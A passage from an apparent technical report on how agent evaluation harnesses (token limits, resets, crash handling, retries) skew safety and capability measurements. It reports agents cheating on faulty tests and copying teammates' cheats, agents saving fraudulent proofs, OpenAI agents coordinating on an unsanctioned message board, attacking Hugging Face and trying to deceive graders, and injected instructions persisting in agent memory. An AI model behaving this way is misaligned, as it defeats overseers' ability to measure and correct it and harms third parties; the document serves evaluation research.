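| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
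| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The HealthBench gain is measured in the benchmark's own points. The two large gains varied widely between models, so they are a poor guide to any single model's gain. A low limit isn't always harmful, since HealthBench scores barely changed with a budget more than 600 times as large.

Hacking is one of the areas where limits matter most. McFadyen and colleagues also analyzed two earlier AISI tests. The first has 71 puzzles in which the agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. The second, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while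 Claude Mythos Preview leveled off after completing most of the steps.

OpenAI reports that in AISI's cyber-range evaluation, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the higher limit. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated what an attacker with a larger budget could do. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under a given budget, rather than as the most the model can do.

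The number of attempts is a limit too. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. At that rate, an evaluation that allowed only one attempt at the second range would record a failure 70% of the time.

More attempts can't always replace longer ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with several shorter runs using the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget worked best on benchmarks of separate questions and worst on those where the agent's environment keeps its state between turns. This fits the hazard calculation. An agent that needs a long run to do something won't manage it in several short ones if the environment is reset after each.

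McFadyen and colleagues warn that turn limits and timeouts can make a curve of performance against token budget level off, just as it would if the agent had reached its limit. If a harness allows 50 million tokens but stops every run at 100 turns, most runs may end after 3 million tokens. The curve will be flat beyond that point, and a reader who doesn't know about the turn limit will conclude that a larger budget doesn't help.

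An old limit can also become too low for new models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. Using the same token limit every year makes scores easy to compare, but the scores may leave out more of what each new generation can do with a larger budget.

If a product has its own turn limit, testing with that limit accurately represents a single session. But a user can often tell the agent to continue, and an attacker who runs the model through a custom scaffold can remove the limit. The evaluator should therefore use the limit that the user or attacker being considered would face.

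### Memory and running time

Limits on computer resources can end a run before the agent has used many turns or tokens. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which specifies the memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic had been enforcing these figures strictly, so a brief spike in memory use could kill a run. It then tested six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model and tasks.

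Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under strictly enforced resource limits to 2.1% with three times the specified resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. Up to three times the specification, the success rate changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit raised success by almost 4 more percentage points, while errors fell by only another 1.6. The total gain in success over strict enforcement was 6 points.

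The extra gain came from methods that hadn't been possible before. In one task, some models began by installing a large set of standard data-science packages, and under a tight limit the run ended during the installation. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory. A resource limit can therefore change which strategies appear in a test, as well as how many runs crash. In a hacking test, a tight limit might rule out a password-cracking method that needs a lot of memory, even though a real attacker could easily run it.

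The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks that need fewer resources. Across 227 problems with 10 attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Both experiments measured success at ordinary programming, so they show that resource limits can change results, but not how much those limits change the rate of dangerous acts.

Whether an agent finishes within a time limit also depends on how fast the model's servers respond. Anthropic noticed that success rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, although it didn't measure this formally. With a one-hour limit, an agent that needs 50 minutes on a quiet night might time out on a busy afternoon. McFadyen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by repeating every run in which a single model response took longer than 90 minutes.

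Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to set its limits. The maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose settings that didn't affect the final scores. Every task now has a time limit of 8 hours, which the most capable models rarely or never reach, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes still does. It used 21.6 billion tokens across its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

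In safety tests, the evaluator should increase the time limit until both the success rate and the rate of harmful acts stop changing. A limit that doesn't affect the success rate may still affect the rate of harmful acts, since an agent can finish the useful part of a task early and do damage afterward.

### Early successes and the 100-step cap

One argument for short limits is that agents tend to succeed early or not at all. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 1,507 known software vulnerabilities, usually giving them 100 steps to write an input that triggered the flaw. Successes were more common in the early steps, and failures were more common between steps 80 and 100. The researchers also noticed that agents often used up their steps on unproductive attempts. If most of the unfinished runs were doing this, a higher limit would have increased the cost but added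 few successes.

When every unfinished run counts as a failure, failures will always cluster near the step limit. The number of successes at each stage is also misleading, because fewer runs are left at the later stages. Suppose 100 runs start with a limit of 100 steps, and 20 of them succeed in the first 20 steps. By step 80, only 10 runs are still going, because the rest have succeeded or given up, and 2 of those 10 succeed in the last 20 steps. Successes have fallen from 20 to 2, but a run that is still going has a 20% chance of success in both periods, and it could well succeed after step 100.

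The amount of work an agent can do under a given step limit also varies. In CyberGym, GPT-5 solved 7.7% of a sample of tasks with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning effort, both with a limit of 100 steps. This suggests the number of steps wasn't GPT-5's main obstacle. Newer models, which make better use of long runs, might gain more from a higher limit.

As a direct test, an evaluator could let a random sample of the runs that reached step 100 continue to step 500. If almost none succeeded, the evaluator could keep the 100-step limit, which uses less compute.

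### Short safety tests and long tasks

Some safety tests stop much earlier. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduced OS-BLIND, which tests agents that operate a desktop computer. The user's request is always harmless, but carrying it out can cause harm, for example by sending confidential passwords to an outsider. Open-source agents get 20 steps per task, while Claude agents get 15 because they cost more to run and are better at finding the right place to click.

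OS-BLIND counts a run as a successful attack only if it produces a concrete harmful outcome. If an agent would send the passwords on step 17, the attack succeeds under the open-source limit but not under the Claude limit. This difference could make Claude look somewhat safer than the open-source models, unless its accuracy fully makes up for the missing steps. The measured harm rates were high despite the limits, so the benchmark's main warning still holds, and longer runs could only have strengthened it.

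These limits are very short compared with the tasks that agents can now do. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. OpenAI cites METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The estimate was about 13 hours at first, and about 6 hours after METR excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or scoring.

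If a person needs about five seconds for each click or typed entry, 20 steps take less than two minutes. The comparison with METR's time horizons is rough, because METR's tasks are mostly about software and a time horizon isn't the time the agent itself spends. Still, people are likely to give agents work hundreds of times longer than these tests.

### Does behavior get worse late in a run?

Whether the extra length adds danger depends on how the hazard changes over the run, and evidence on that is limited. Ding and colleagues recorded the step at which agents first refused to continue. Claude's refusals almost always came on the first step, and refusals after step 5 were extremely rare across the agents. The researchers suggest that an agent checks for danger when it first sees the task and seldom checks again after starting work.

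That would be worrying in a long task, where a danger may first appear on step 300. But the count of refusals has the same weakness as CyberGym's count of successes. The agents that recognized the danger most easily had already refused, so the later steps come mostly from tasks in which the danger was hard to recognize. Also, no OS-BLIND run reaches step 300.

Some evidence suggests that an agent's work can get worse over time. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly without telling them whether they were right, the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one on HealthBench, but kept their correct answers on SWE-Bench Pro. The performance curves can't show this decline because they plot the best answer so far, which never gets worse. To find late failures, evaluators need to plot what the agent does at each stage.

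Long runs also use parts of the scaffold that short runs never reach. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so scaffolds for long tasks use *compaction*, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction when the text exceeded 130,000 tokens. Developers have good reason to use it, since OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its hacking tests with compaction.

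Suppose the user's first message includes an instruction never to contact customers, and the summary leaves it out. The agent may follow the instruction perfectly until the summary replaces the message, then email a customer soon afterward. A test with a limit of 64,000 tokens would never trigger the compaction, so it couldn't reveal the problem. Compaction is a real mechanism that could make the hazard zero up to a certain point and positive after it, although none of these studies measured how often it leads to harm.

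Evaluators can test the later part of a run without repeating the earlier part each time. They let a few runs continue for a long time, save the state at several points, and start many short runs from each saved state. In the example where the danger begins at step 1,500, a 1,000-step run that starts from step 1,400 would fail about 16% of the time. The saved state has to include everything that changes during a long run, such as the temperature of the motors, the files on the disk and the agent's memory. If the harness restores only some of these, the short runs will start from a cleaner situation than the agent would face in a long run.

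## Resets: damage that builds up, persists or spreads between runs

Most harnesses restore a clean environment before every run instead of continuing from a saved state. In the notation of Towers and colleagues, a reset draws a starting state from a fixed distribution μ, so the test measures how the agent behaves when it starts from those states. A product that goes from one task to the next without a reset will soon reach states that μ doesn't contain.

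Suppose a coding agent leaves behind temporary files that take up 2% of the disk after every task, and the disk starts 1% full. If each task runs in a fresh container (a disposable simulated computer), the disk is only 3% full at the end of each task, and the agent never runs out of space however often the evaluator repeats the test. On a single machine that is never reset, the disk is 99% full after 49 tasks, and the 50th task runs out of space. The table shows the results for 1,000 tasks, assuming that once a machine runs out of space, every later task on it also fails.

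| Tasks per machine before a reset | Disk use after the last task | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0 |
| 10 | 21% | 0 |
| 40 | 81% | 0 |
| 100 | 100% | 510 |

An evaluator who compared the disk before and after a single run would find the extra 2% and could predict a failure near task 50 if each task added the same amount. But if the agent also backs up everything it finds from earlier tasks, the first task still adds 2%, the leftovers then grow to 6%, 14%, 30% and 62% of the disk, and the sixth task fills it. To catch this, the evaluator has to run at least a few long series of tasks on the same machine.

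An agent that finds the disk full might delete files to make room, including somebody else's, which may be worse than running out of space. An agent tested in fresh containers never encounters a full disk.

Clean starts are still useful because, without them, an agent's score on one task depends on which tasks came before it. An evaluator can keep the clean runs for comparing agents and add a smaller set without resets.

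### Automatic resets in parallel environments

Gymnasium can run many copies of an environment in parallel to speed up training and testing. The copies finish at different times, so the library normally resets each one as soon as its run ends. In some autoreset modes, these resets can put misleading entries in the record.

In next-step mode, the default, the step on which a robot falls returns an observation of the fallen robot. On the next call, the library ignores the policy's action, resets that environment and returns its starting observation with a reward of 0. If a recorder stores every call as a real step, the recording will show the robot going from lying on the floor to standing in one step.

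In same-step mode, the environment resets within the call that ends the run. That call returns the old run's reward and termination flag, but its main observation comes from the new run. The library puts the old run's last observation in a separate field. If a recorder doesn't read this field, it will pair a robot's fall with an observation of the robot standing after the reset. A developer can also disable automatic resets and call `reset` from the harness after inspecting the environment.

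Mixing up the two observations also affects training. In the earlier example of the walking robot, an upright state is worth 100. Suppose a time limit stops the robot just as it starts to topple, in a state worth 3. The correct value target is 1 + 0.99 × 3, or about 4. If the algorithm mistakenly uses the first observation of the new run, in which the robot is upright again, the target is 100, and the policy learns that toppling is as good as walking.

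Even the correct final observation may leave out the damage, because it contains only the policy's inputs. A robot's observation might include its joint angles but not the position of the bystander it knocked over. The harness therefore needs to save the full simulator state before each reset.

### Learning without resets

Resetting a physical robot takes a lot of work because a person usually has to pick it up or put objects back. To reduce this work, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together in *Leave no Trace*. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy then tries to return the environment to its starting state. The reset policy also learns a value function, which estimates how likely it is to succeed from a given state. If the estimate falls too low, the system aborts the attempt before the robot reaches a state it can't undo.

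In their experiments, this led to far fewer manual resets and fewer unsafe actions that caused irreversible states. A conventional harness would have hidden those states, because it restores an object whether it has broken or only moved a few centimeters.

A state is irreversible if no sequence of actions leads back to the start. An evaluator can rarely prove this, so a practical rule is to count a state as irreversible if the reset policy fails to return to the start within a set number of attempts and a person has to help. The count then depends on the skill of the reset policy as well as on the damage. If a robot's forward policy knocks over a chair, the resulting state may count as irreversible with a weak reset policy but not with a skilled one.

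If the check that a robot is back at the start covers only its position, a robot that scratches the floor and walks back will count as fully reset. An evaluator also has to report the aborts, for the same reason that emergency stops have to be reported.

EARL, a benchmark that Archit Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests learning algorithms on simulated tasks with very few resets. Both standard algorithms and methods designed for this setting did worse as resets became rarer. EARL measures how well the final policy does from the usual starting states and how much reward the agent collects over its whole time in the environment. These can differ widely, because an agent may spend most of its time stuck in a corner and still produce a policy that scores well when tested from a clean start.

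*SWE-Residual* (2026) starts a language-model agent from the state another agent left behind instead of a clean one. The first agent works on a software task for up to eight hours, two human reviewers assess its changes, and the benchmark then reconstructs the resulting state for the agent under test. The benchmark excludes some runs that crashed or ran out of time. Those runs may have left some of the messiest states, so the benchmark could make inherited work look tidier than it often is.

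*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tests how well agents repair harm after it has happened. Each of the 50 scenarios in its benchmark, BackBench, starts with damage an agent has caused, such as exposed personal data or a misconfigured system. Human annotators compare pairs of repair attempts and choose the better one. A harness that deletes the sandbox after each failure can't measure this ability, which would matter a great deal to a user whose files are gone.

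### Final states that nobody inspects

A disposable sandbox protects the real world from a test, but the harness often deletes the sandbox without checking its final state. The evaluator then has only the transcript, which may look harmless even if the agent left a harmful change behind.

Chen and colleagues measured this gap in REDAgentBench, a set of 1,661 attacks on agents with access to email, banking and other simulated services. Harm rates judged from transcripts were 7.73 to 11.72 percentage points lower than those found by checking the state of the environment, according to Vaughan's (2026) summary of the benchmark.

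Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, examined which harms are missed by judging an agent's transcript and which by judging the state of its environment. They used the same language model and the same list of harms for both judges. The transcript judge read the task, the tool calls and the agent's final message. The state judge saw none of these and used read-only tools to inspect the environment after the run.

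| Test environment | Confirmed harms | Found from transcript | Found from final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and command line | 44 | 68% | 89% |
| Web browser | 22 | 23% | 95% |
| Desktop computer (OS-Harm) | 61 | 67% | 64% |

Of the 127 harms, the state judge alone found 33, the transcript judge alone found 10, and both missed 18. In one browser task, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The transcript showed an ordinary write, and only the browser's stored data showed that the user's card was gone.

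Inspecting the final state can also miss harms. In most of the harms that only the transcript judge found, the agent obeyed a malicious or forbidden instruction but left the environment unchanged. In another case, the state judge couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. A snapshot from before the run would have settled this, and Liu and colleagues save one before and one after each run. In a third case, the harm hadn't taken effect yet when the state judge inspected the environment.

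A single judge given both kinds of evidence missed more harms than the state judge. On the desktop tasks it also checked the environment less often, 7.4 times per run compared with the state judge's 18.5, perhaps because the transcript seemed to make further checks unnecessary. Setia and colleagues instead recommend using two separate judges and flagging a run if either one reports harm. This caught 86% of the harms. It also increases false alarms, because both judges raise them. Of 86 harmless desktop runs, the transcript judge flagged 6 and the state judge flagged 14.

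### Harm that outlasts the run

Some changes an agent makes do their damage in a later session. Bai, Duan and colleagues (*HarnessRisk*, 2026) measured how often agents leave such changes behind. Each of their 128 cases pairs an ordinary task with a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent has to process, such as a web page or a stored note. They ran every case three times on 14 combinations of a model and a scaffold (they call the scaffold a harness).

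A run counts toward the Persistence measure if the attacker's influence enters lasting state, such as memory, a setting or an installed extension, and remains effective after the run ends. Persistence ranged from 4.0% to 23.9% of runs, while the attack success rate ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%.

The two measures can rank agents very differently. GLM-5.2 in the Nanobot scaffold had the lowest attack success rate of all 14 combinations, 12.6%, but ranked tenth on Persistence, at 18.8%. In at least 6% of its runs, something harmful remained even though the attack hadn't achieved its goal. The same model in the Hermes scaffold had a higher attack success rate, 23.8%, but a Persistence of only 4.0%.

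These figures are less certain than the attack success rates. GPT-5.4 graded every run, and it agreed with human labels on Persistence 84.3% of the time, so a difference of a few points may not be real. Bai and colleagues also recreate the whole environment, including its persistent state, before each run. The grader therefore has to judge whether a planted change would still work in the next session, because no second session tests it.

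*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three command-line coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In all three, text that the agent wrote to a project's or user's memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session. Deleting the file didn't fully remove the text, because a copy remained in the session transcript. To measure harm in later sessions, an evaluator can keep the state from the first session, start a second one with an ordinary task, and see what the agent does.

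### Incomplete resets

The copy in the transcript also shows how a reset can fail in the opposite way, by leaving behind something the evaluator believes is gone. The evaluator then scores the next run as a fresh attempt, although it isn't one.

Language-model agents keep state in several places. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that removing messages from a model's prompt doesn't undo a file write or a request already sent to another server. A reset also has to clear the session history, the agent's long-term memory, and the intermediate calculations that the model's server saves to avoid processing the same text twice. In an experiment the paper cites, calculations left over from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, even though the request no longer contained the abandoned text.

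A partial reset can be worse than none. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) used 319 saved states in which an agent had stored a wrong value about two-thirds of the way through a task. Two other models continued from each state under four conditions, giving 2,552 continuations in all. Removing the mistake from the history did harm when the wrong value remained in the environment. An agent that can see its earlier mistake has a reason to go back and correct it, and cleaning the history removes that reason.

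A harmful change left over from the previous run can also make a safe agent look dangerous, if the grader attributes the result to that agent. A checksum of the files, memory and settings at the start of each run would catch many of these cases, but it would miss changes left on a server outside the sandbox.

### Agents that see each other's work

Resets separate an agent from other agents as well as from its own past. This makes the test unrepresentative if the deployed agent will work in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with more than 20,000 agent sessions, on how much difference this separation makes.

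Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating. In some conditions, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check had labeled each submission "accepted" or "rejected".

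Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time, while 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated. This difference combines the effect of the teammate's cheat with that of a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. A later experiment isolates the effect of the teammate's cheat by varying only the number of accepted cheats in the record.

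| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | Cheated with one in view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

The effect is still large, but not every model shows it. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. An evaluator might see a difference of only a few percentage points between GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 when testing them on their own, but the difference is 86 points when the record contains one accepted cheat.

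In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents a working method. A harness that blocks a harmful act but leaves the attempt where other agents can read it may therefore spread the behavior while reporting it as prevented.

In another experiment, Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record after they had seen an accepted cheat. When the new problem came in the same conversation, 70% cheated on it, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. A harness that resets by opening a new conversation for every task would miss most of this carry-over, but it would still occur in a product with long conversations.

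Files left over from an agent's own earlier run could have a similar effect. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own previous attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. If a reset misses a file from a run in which the agent cheated, the next run may be partly a copy of that one but be mistaken for independent evidence that the agent cheats.

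The experiments have limits. About four-fifths of the sessions used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. The spread depends heavily on the task. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbor cheated on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 such agents did on the second.

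The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of Google DeepMind agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library that automatically saved every accepted proof. No one had planted a cheat, but agents that searched the library for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. The agent that discovered the most general cheat also saved it in its own memory for future runs, so resetting the proof files alone wouldn't have removed it.

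### Runs that were not independent

In the DeepMind case, the agents were supposed to share their work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents shared theirs during a cybersecurity evaluation that was meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

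Most statistics on agent runs assume that one run doesn't affect another, but METR found runs that did. Agents working on the same task formed teams, so repeated attempts were no longer separate measurements. Other agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. A failure in such a run doesn't show what the agent could have done alone, and a success may depend on work from hundreds of other runs.

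The usual formula for grouped data shows how much information this can cost. If n runs fall into groups of m, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 1,000 runs, groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about 95. A confidence interval that treats them as 1,000 independent runs will be less than a third as wide as it should be.

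Sharing also makes rare behavior hard to measure. Suppose one run in 1,000 would discover a certain cheat by itself. Among 1,200 isolated runs, about one would use it. If the runs instead share a message board and copy whatever works, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds the cheat and it spreads to the others, and a 30% chance that none does. The evaluator would then see a cheating rate of either nearly 100% or exactly 0%, when the rate for isolated runs is 0.1%.

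OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a reset that failed to restore the separation between agents. Agents in earlier training runs had used a shared internal service as a message board. Their activity caused an outage in early July, and OpenAI rebuilt the service. The rebuild also erased the messages, though the leaders of the response didn't yet know about the message board. By July 8, agents in the resumed evaluations had set up another one, because the rebuild didn't remove whatever tendency to communicate the models had learned in training.

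The problem would not have shown up in the scores either. Many agents kept looking for ways to deceive the grader long after they had an answer it would have accepted, and OpenAI says this extra effort didn't improve their scores.

How strongly the agents influenced each other remains unclear. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the message board were a small minority. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Some might have behaved badly without any messages. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the transcripts, and warns that these agents were often unreliable.

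Vaid's experiments avoid the first of these problems because the researcher, rather than the agent, decided who would see a cheat. An evaluator could similarly run a random sample of tasks one at a time, each on its own infrastructure, and compare the results with those from the full batch. A large difference would suggest that the runs in the batch affected one another or competed for the same computing resources.

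## Swallowed errors and missing runs

A run may crash and leave no result because the sandbox ran out of memory, the model's server stopped responding, or the grading code hit a bug. The harness then needs a rule for handling the missing result.

Suppose an evaluator starts 1,000 runs and 100 of them crash. Of the remaining 900 runs, 450 complete the task and 18 contain an unsafe act. The harness can score each crashed run as zero, drop it from the calculation, retry it until it no longer crashes, or report it as a separate outcome.

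| Treatment of a crash | Success rate | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Score it zero | 45% | 1.8% |
| Drop it | 50% | 2.0% |
| Retry until it completes | about 50% | about 2.0% |
| Report it separately | 45% to 55% | 1.8% to 11.8% |

Scoring a crashed run as zero gives the lowest possible success rate in a capability benchmark, but in a safety benchmark zero usually means "no harm recorded", so the same rule gives the most favorable result possible. A developer can introduce this mistake by copying error-handling code unchanged from a capability benchmark into a safety benchmark.

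*scBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the zero rule to 394 problems in analyzing gene activity in single cells. If a run crashes or times out, the harness grades whatever is in the answer file, and the run scores zero if there is no file. The harness does not retry runs, and it keeps a complete record of each one. A biologist whose agent crashes gets no answer either, so zero is a fair score. It would be unfair in a test of whether an agent can break into a computer network, because a crash would count as evidence that the agent can't.

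The direction of the bias depends on which event the score counts. LatticeFlow's *Python Scorers* has an example that measures how often a system rejects an input. A request that times out gives no evidence of whether the system would have rejected it, and scoring it as zero would make the rejection rate too low. The code therefore raises an error, which marks the sample as failed, and the results list failed samples separately.

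### How much the missing runs could matter

If u of n runs are known to be unsafe and m have no result, the share of unsafe runs is somewhere between

u / n and (u + m) / n

The lower limit assumes that every missing run was safe, and the upper limit assumes that every one was unsafe. In the example, these are 18/1,000 and 118/1,000. The range is m/n wide, so a larger test with the same crash rate doesn't narrow it. With 100,000 runs, it would still span 10 percentage points. The range also doesn't include the uncertainty from testing a limited number of runs.

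Both extremes may be unlikely, so it helps to calculate how many of the missing runs would have to be unsafe to change a decision. If the evaluator would reject an agent with an unsafe rate above 5%, this agent fails when more than 32 of the 100 crashed runs were unsafe. The evaluator can then use the causes of the crashes to judge whether that many is plausible.

Crashes can also make the less safe of two agents look safer. A second agent with no crashes and 30 unsafe runs in 1,000 has an unsafe rate of 3.0%, which looks worse than the first agent's 2.0%, but the first agent's true rate could be almost four times as high as the second's. The number of missing results can differ this much between real agents. When Masters and colleagues compared two scaffolds that used the same version of GPT-4o on 500 software repair tasks, one submitted nothing for 50 tasks and the other for 4.

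The records of the crashed runs can narrow the range. Suppose the agent acted unsafely before the crash in 30 of the 100 runs, 20 crashed before the agent did anything, and the other 50 are unclear. The first 30 count as unsafe, whatever happened afterward. The 20 can be left out because the agent's behavior can't have caused those crashes. Of the remaining 980 runs, between 48 and 98 were unsafe, or 4.9% to 10.0%. The lower limit is more than twice the 2.0% the evaluator would get by dropping every crashed run.

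### Crashes that risky actions cause

Dropping crashed runs gives the right rate of unsafe behavior only if those runs would have been unsafe as often as the others. This is a reasonable assumption when a data center loses power, but not when the agent caused the crash.

A language-model agent that deletes system files can crash its own container. One that changes the firewall settings may cut the connection to the harness, which then records a network failure. Similarly, the robot in the earlier example hit a shelf so hard that the simulation became invalid. In each case, the error message describes a technical fault, and the harness may group it with faults the agent didn't cause.

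The following numbers fit the example of 1,000 runs exactly:

| | Completed | Crashed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs | 18 | 54 | 72 |
| Safe runs | 882 | 46 | 928 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Here, three-quarters of the unsafe runs crash, compared with about 5% of the safe ones, so counting only completed runs lowers the measured unsafe rate from its true value of 7.2% to 2.0%.

Safe runs could also crash more often than unsafe ones. For instance, a careful agent might make extra checks and use up its quota of server requests. But even if every crashed run was safe, the true rate would be 1.8%, only 0.2 points below the rate among completed runs. If every crashed run was unsafe, the true rate would be 9.8 points above it. When unsafe acts are rare, leaving out crashed runs can understate their rate by much more than it can overstate it.

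### Retrying until a run completes

Retrying crashed runs leaves no gaps in the results, but the completed runs still come only from attempts that didn't crash. In the example, the harness would need about 1,111 attempts to get 1,000 completed runs, and about 2.0% of the completed runs would be unsafe. Based on the table above, the harness would have discarded about 60 unsafe attempts. The report would show 1,000 runs and 1,000 results, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

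Retrying crashed runs has one advantage over dropping them, which is that it preserves each task's share of the results. If half of the tasks never crash and the other half crash 20% of the time, dropping the crashed runs reduces the second half to 44% of the results, while retrying keeps it at 50%. Within each task, however, the harness still keeps only the attempts that completed.

In a capability test, retries can give an agent extra chances. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of attempts, fails in 30% and crashes its own environment in 20%. It would score 50% if the harness counted crashes as failures, and 62.5% if it retried every crashed attempt until one finished without crashing.

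UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, part of the documentation for the Inspect AI evaluation framework, warns that if certain inputs trigger a bug in the agent, retries give those inputs more attempts and may raise their chance of success. It recommends checking afterward that samples with retries don't have significantly different results from samples without them.

That check can catch inputs that behave differently, but it can't show what the crashed attempts would have done. If all the tasks in the example are equally difficult, retried samples and the rest both end up with an unsafe rate of 2.0%, so the check finds no difference even though the true rate is 7.2%. The evaluator would have to look at the abandoned attempts.

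Some retry tools keep part of the evidence. Tinker, a service for training language models, has an option that repeats failed runs in fresh environments. By default, it allows a total of three retries per group of runs, and an error after that stops the whole group. It returns only the completed runs, along with a list of all errors, including those from runs it later repeated successfully. An evaluator can therefore count the failures but may not be able to see what the agent was doing when an attempt failed.

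### RLlib's automatic restarts

RLlib is the reinforcement-learning library of Ray, a framework for running programs on many machines. According to Ray's *Fault tolerance and elastic training*, RLlib can recover failed workers in both training and evaluation. Another setting, `restart_failed_sub_environments`, which is off by default, lets it restart a single environment without passing the error up to the rest of the program.

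In Ray's code, the function that executes an action catches any error from the environment. It adds 1 to a count of failed steps, logs the error, rebuilds the environment and returns a failure marker. The sampling function, which collects the runs, then starts over with a forced reset.

The runs that already finished during that call are lost too, because the function only returns them at the end. Suppose an evaluator requests 20 runs in one call, the environment handles them one at a time, and each has a 5% chance of crashing. The chance that all 20 finish without a crash is 36%. Otherwise, RLlib discards everything it has collected in that call and starts over until 20 runs in a row finish, so the evaluator always receives 20 complete runs.

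When one environment fails, Ray's sampling code for single agents rebuilds and resets all of them, so one robot's crash also erases the unfinished runs of the robots beside it. This contradicts Ray's description of the setting, in which the faulty environment is "silently restarted under the hood" without disturbing the others that run in parallel.

Ray also provides an error, `StepFailedRecreateEnvError`, for simulators that regularly crash in a known way. A developer can detect such a crash and raise this error so that RLlib restarts the environment without logging the crash. According to Ray's documentation, this can lead to an infinite loop of resets.

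This makes sense if a simulator crashes at random once an hour and fills the log with identical messages. But a simulator might crash regularly because it can't handle violent collisions. The special error would then leave the most dangerous runs unexplained. The count of failed steps still goes up, so an evaluator who checks it might learn that 12 steps had failed, but not that the robot had been about to hit someone each time. Failed resets leave less evidence because, with restarts on, the code logs the error and tries again until a reset succeeds, without adding to the count.

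### When an error becomes a reward of zero

Errors can also occur after the run, in the code that assigns the reward. Prime Intellect's Verifiers and Hugging Face's TRL are libraries that support reinforcement learning for language models. In the versions that Masters and colleagues examined, Verifiers gives a run a reward of 0 if the reward function raises an error, and TRL stores a missing value if the reward function returns nothing.

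The difference matters because the training method they support compares each run with the average of a group. Suppose four runs all deserve a reward of 1, but the grader crashes on the last one. If the harness records the crash as a zero, the average is 0.75. The first three runs then appear 0.25 better than average and the last 0.75 worse, so training pushes the model away from a good answer. If the harness left out the missing reward, the other three rewards would all equal the average, and training wouldn't push the model toward or away from any of those answers.

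TRL doesn't fully avoid this problem. It adds up the rewards for each run and skips missing values, so a run whose only reward is missing still gets a total of 0.

Scoring a grader crash as 0 has the opposite effect when rewards are penalties. Suppose a safe run earns 0 and an unsafe one earns −1. An unsafe run that crashes the grader then gets 0, the best score available. If the model's behavior affects how often the grader crashes, training could teach it to cause crashes rather than avoid unsafe acts. Feldt's aircraft-braking controllers got their perfect scores in a similar way, when forces overflowed to zero.

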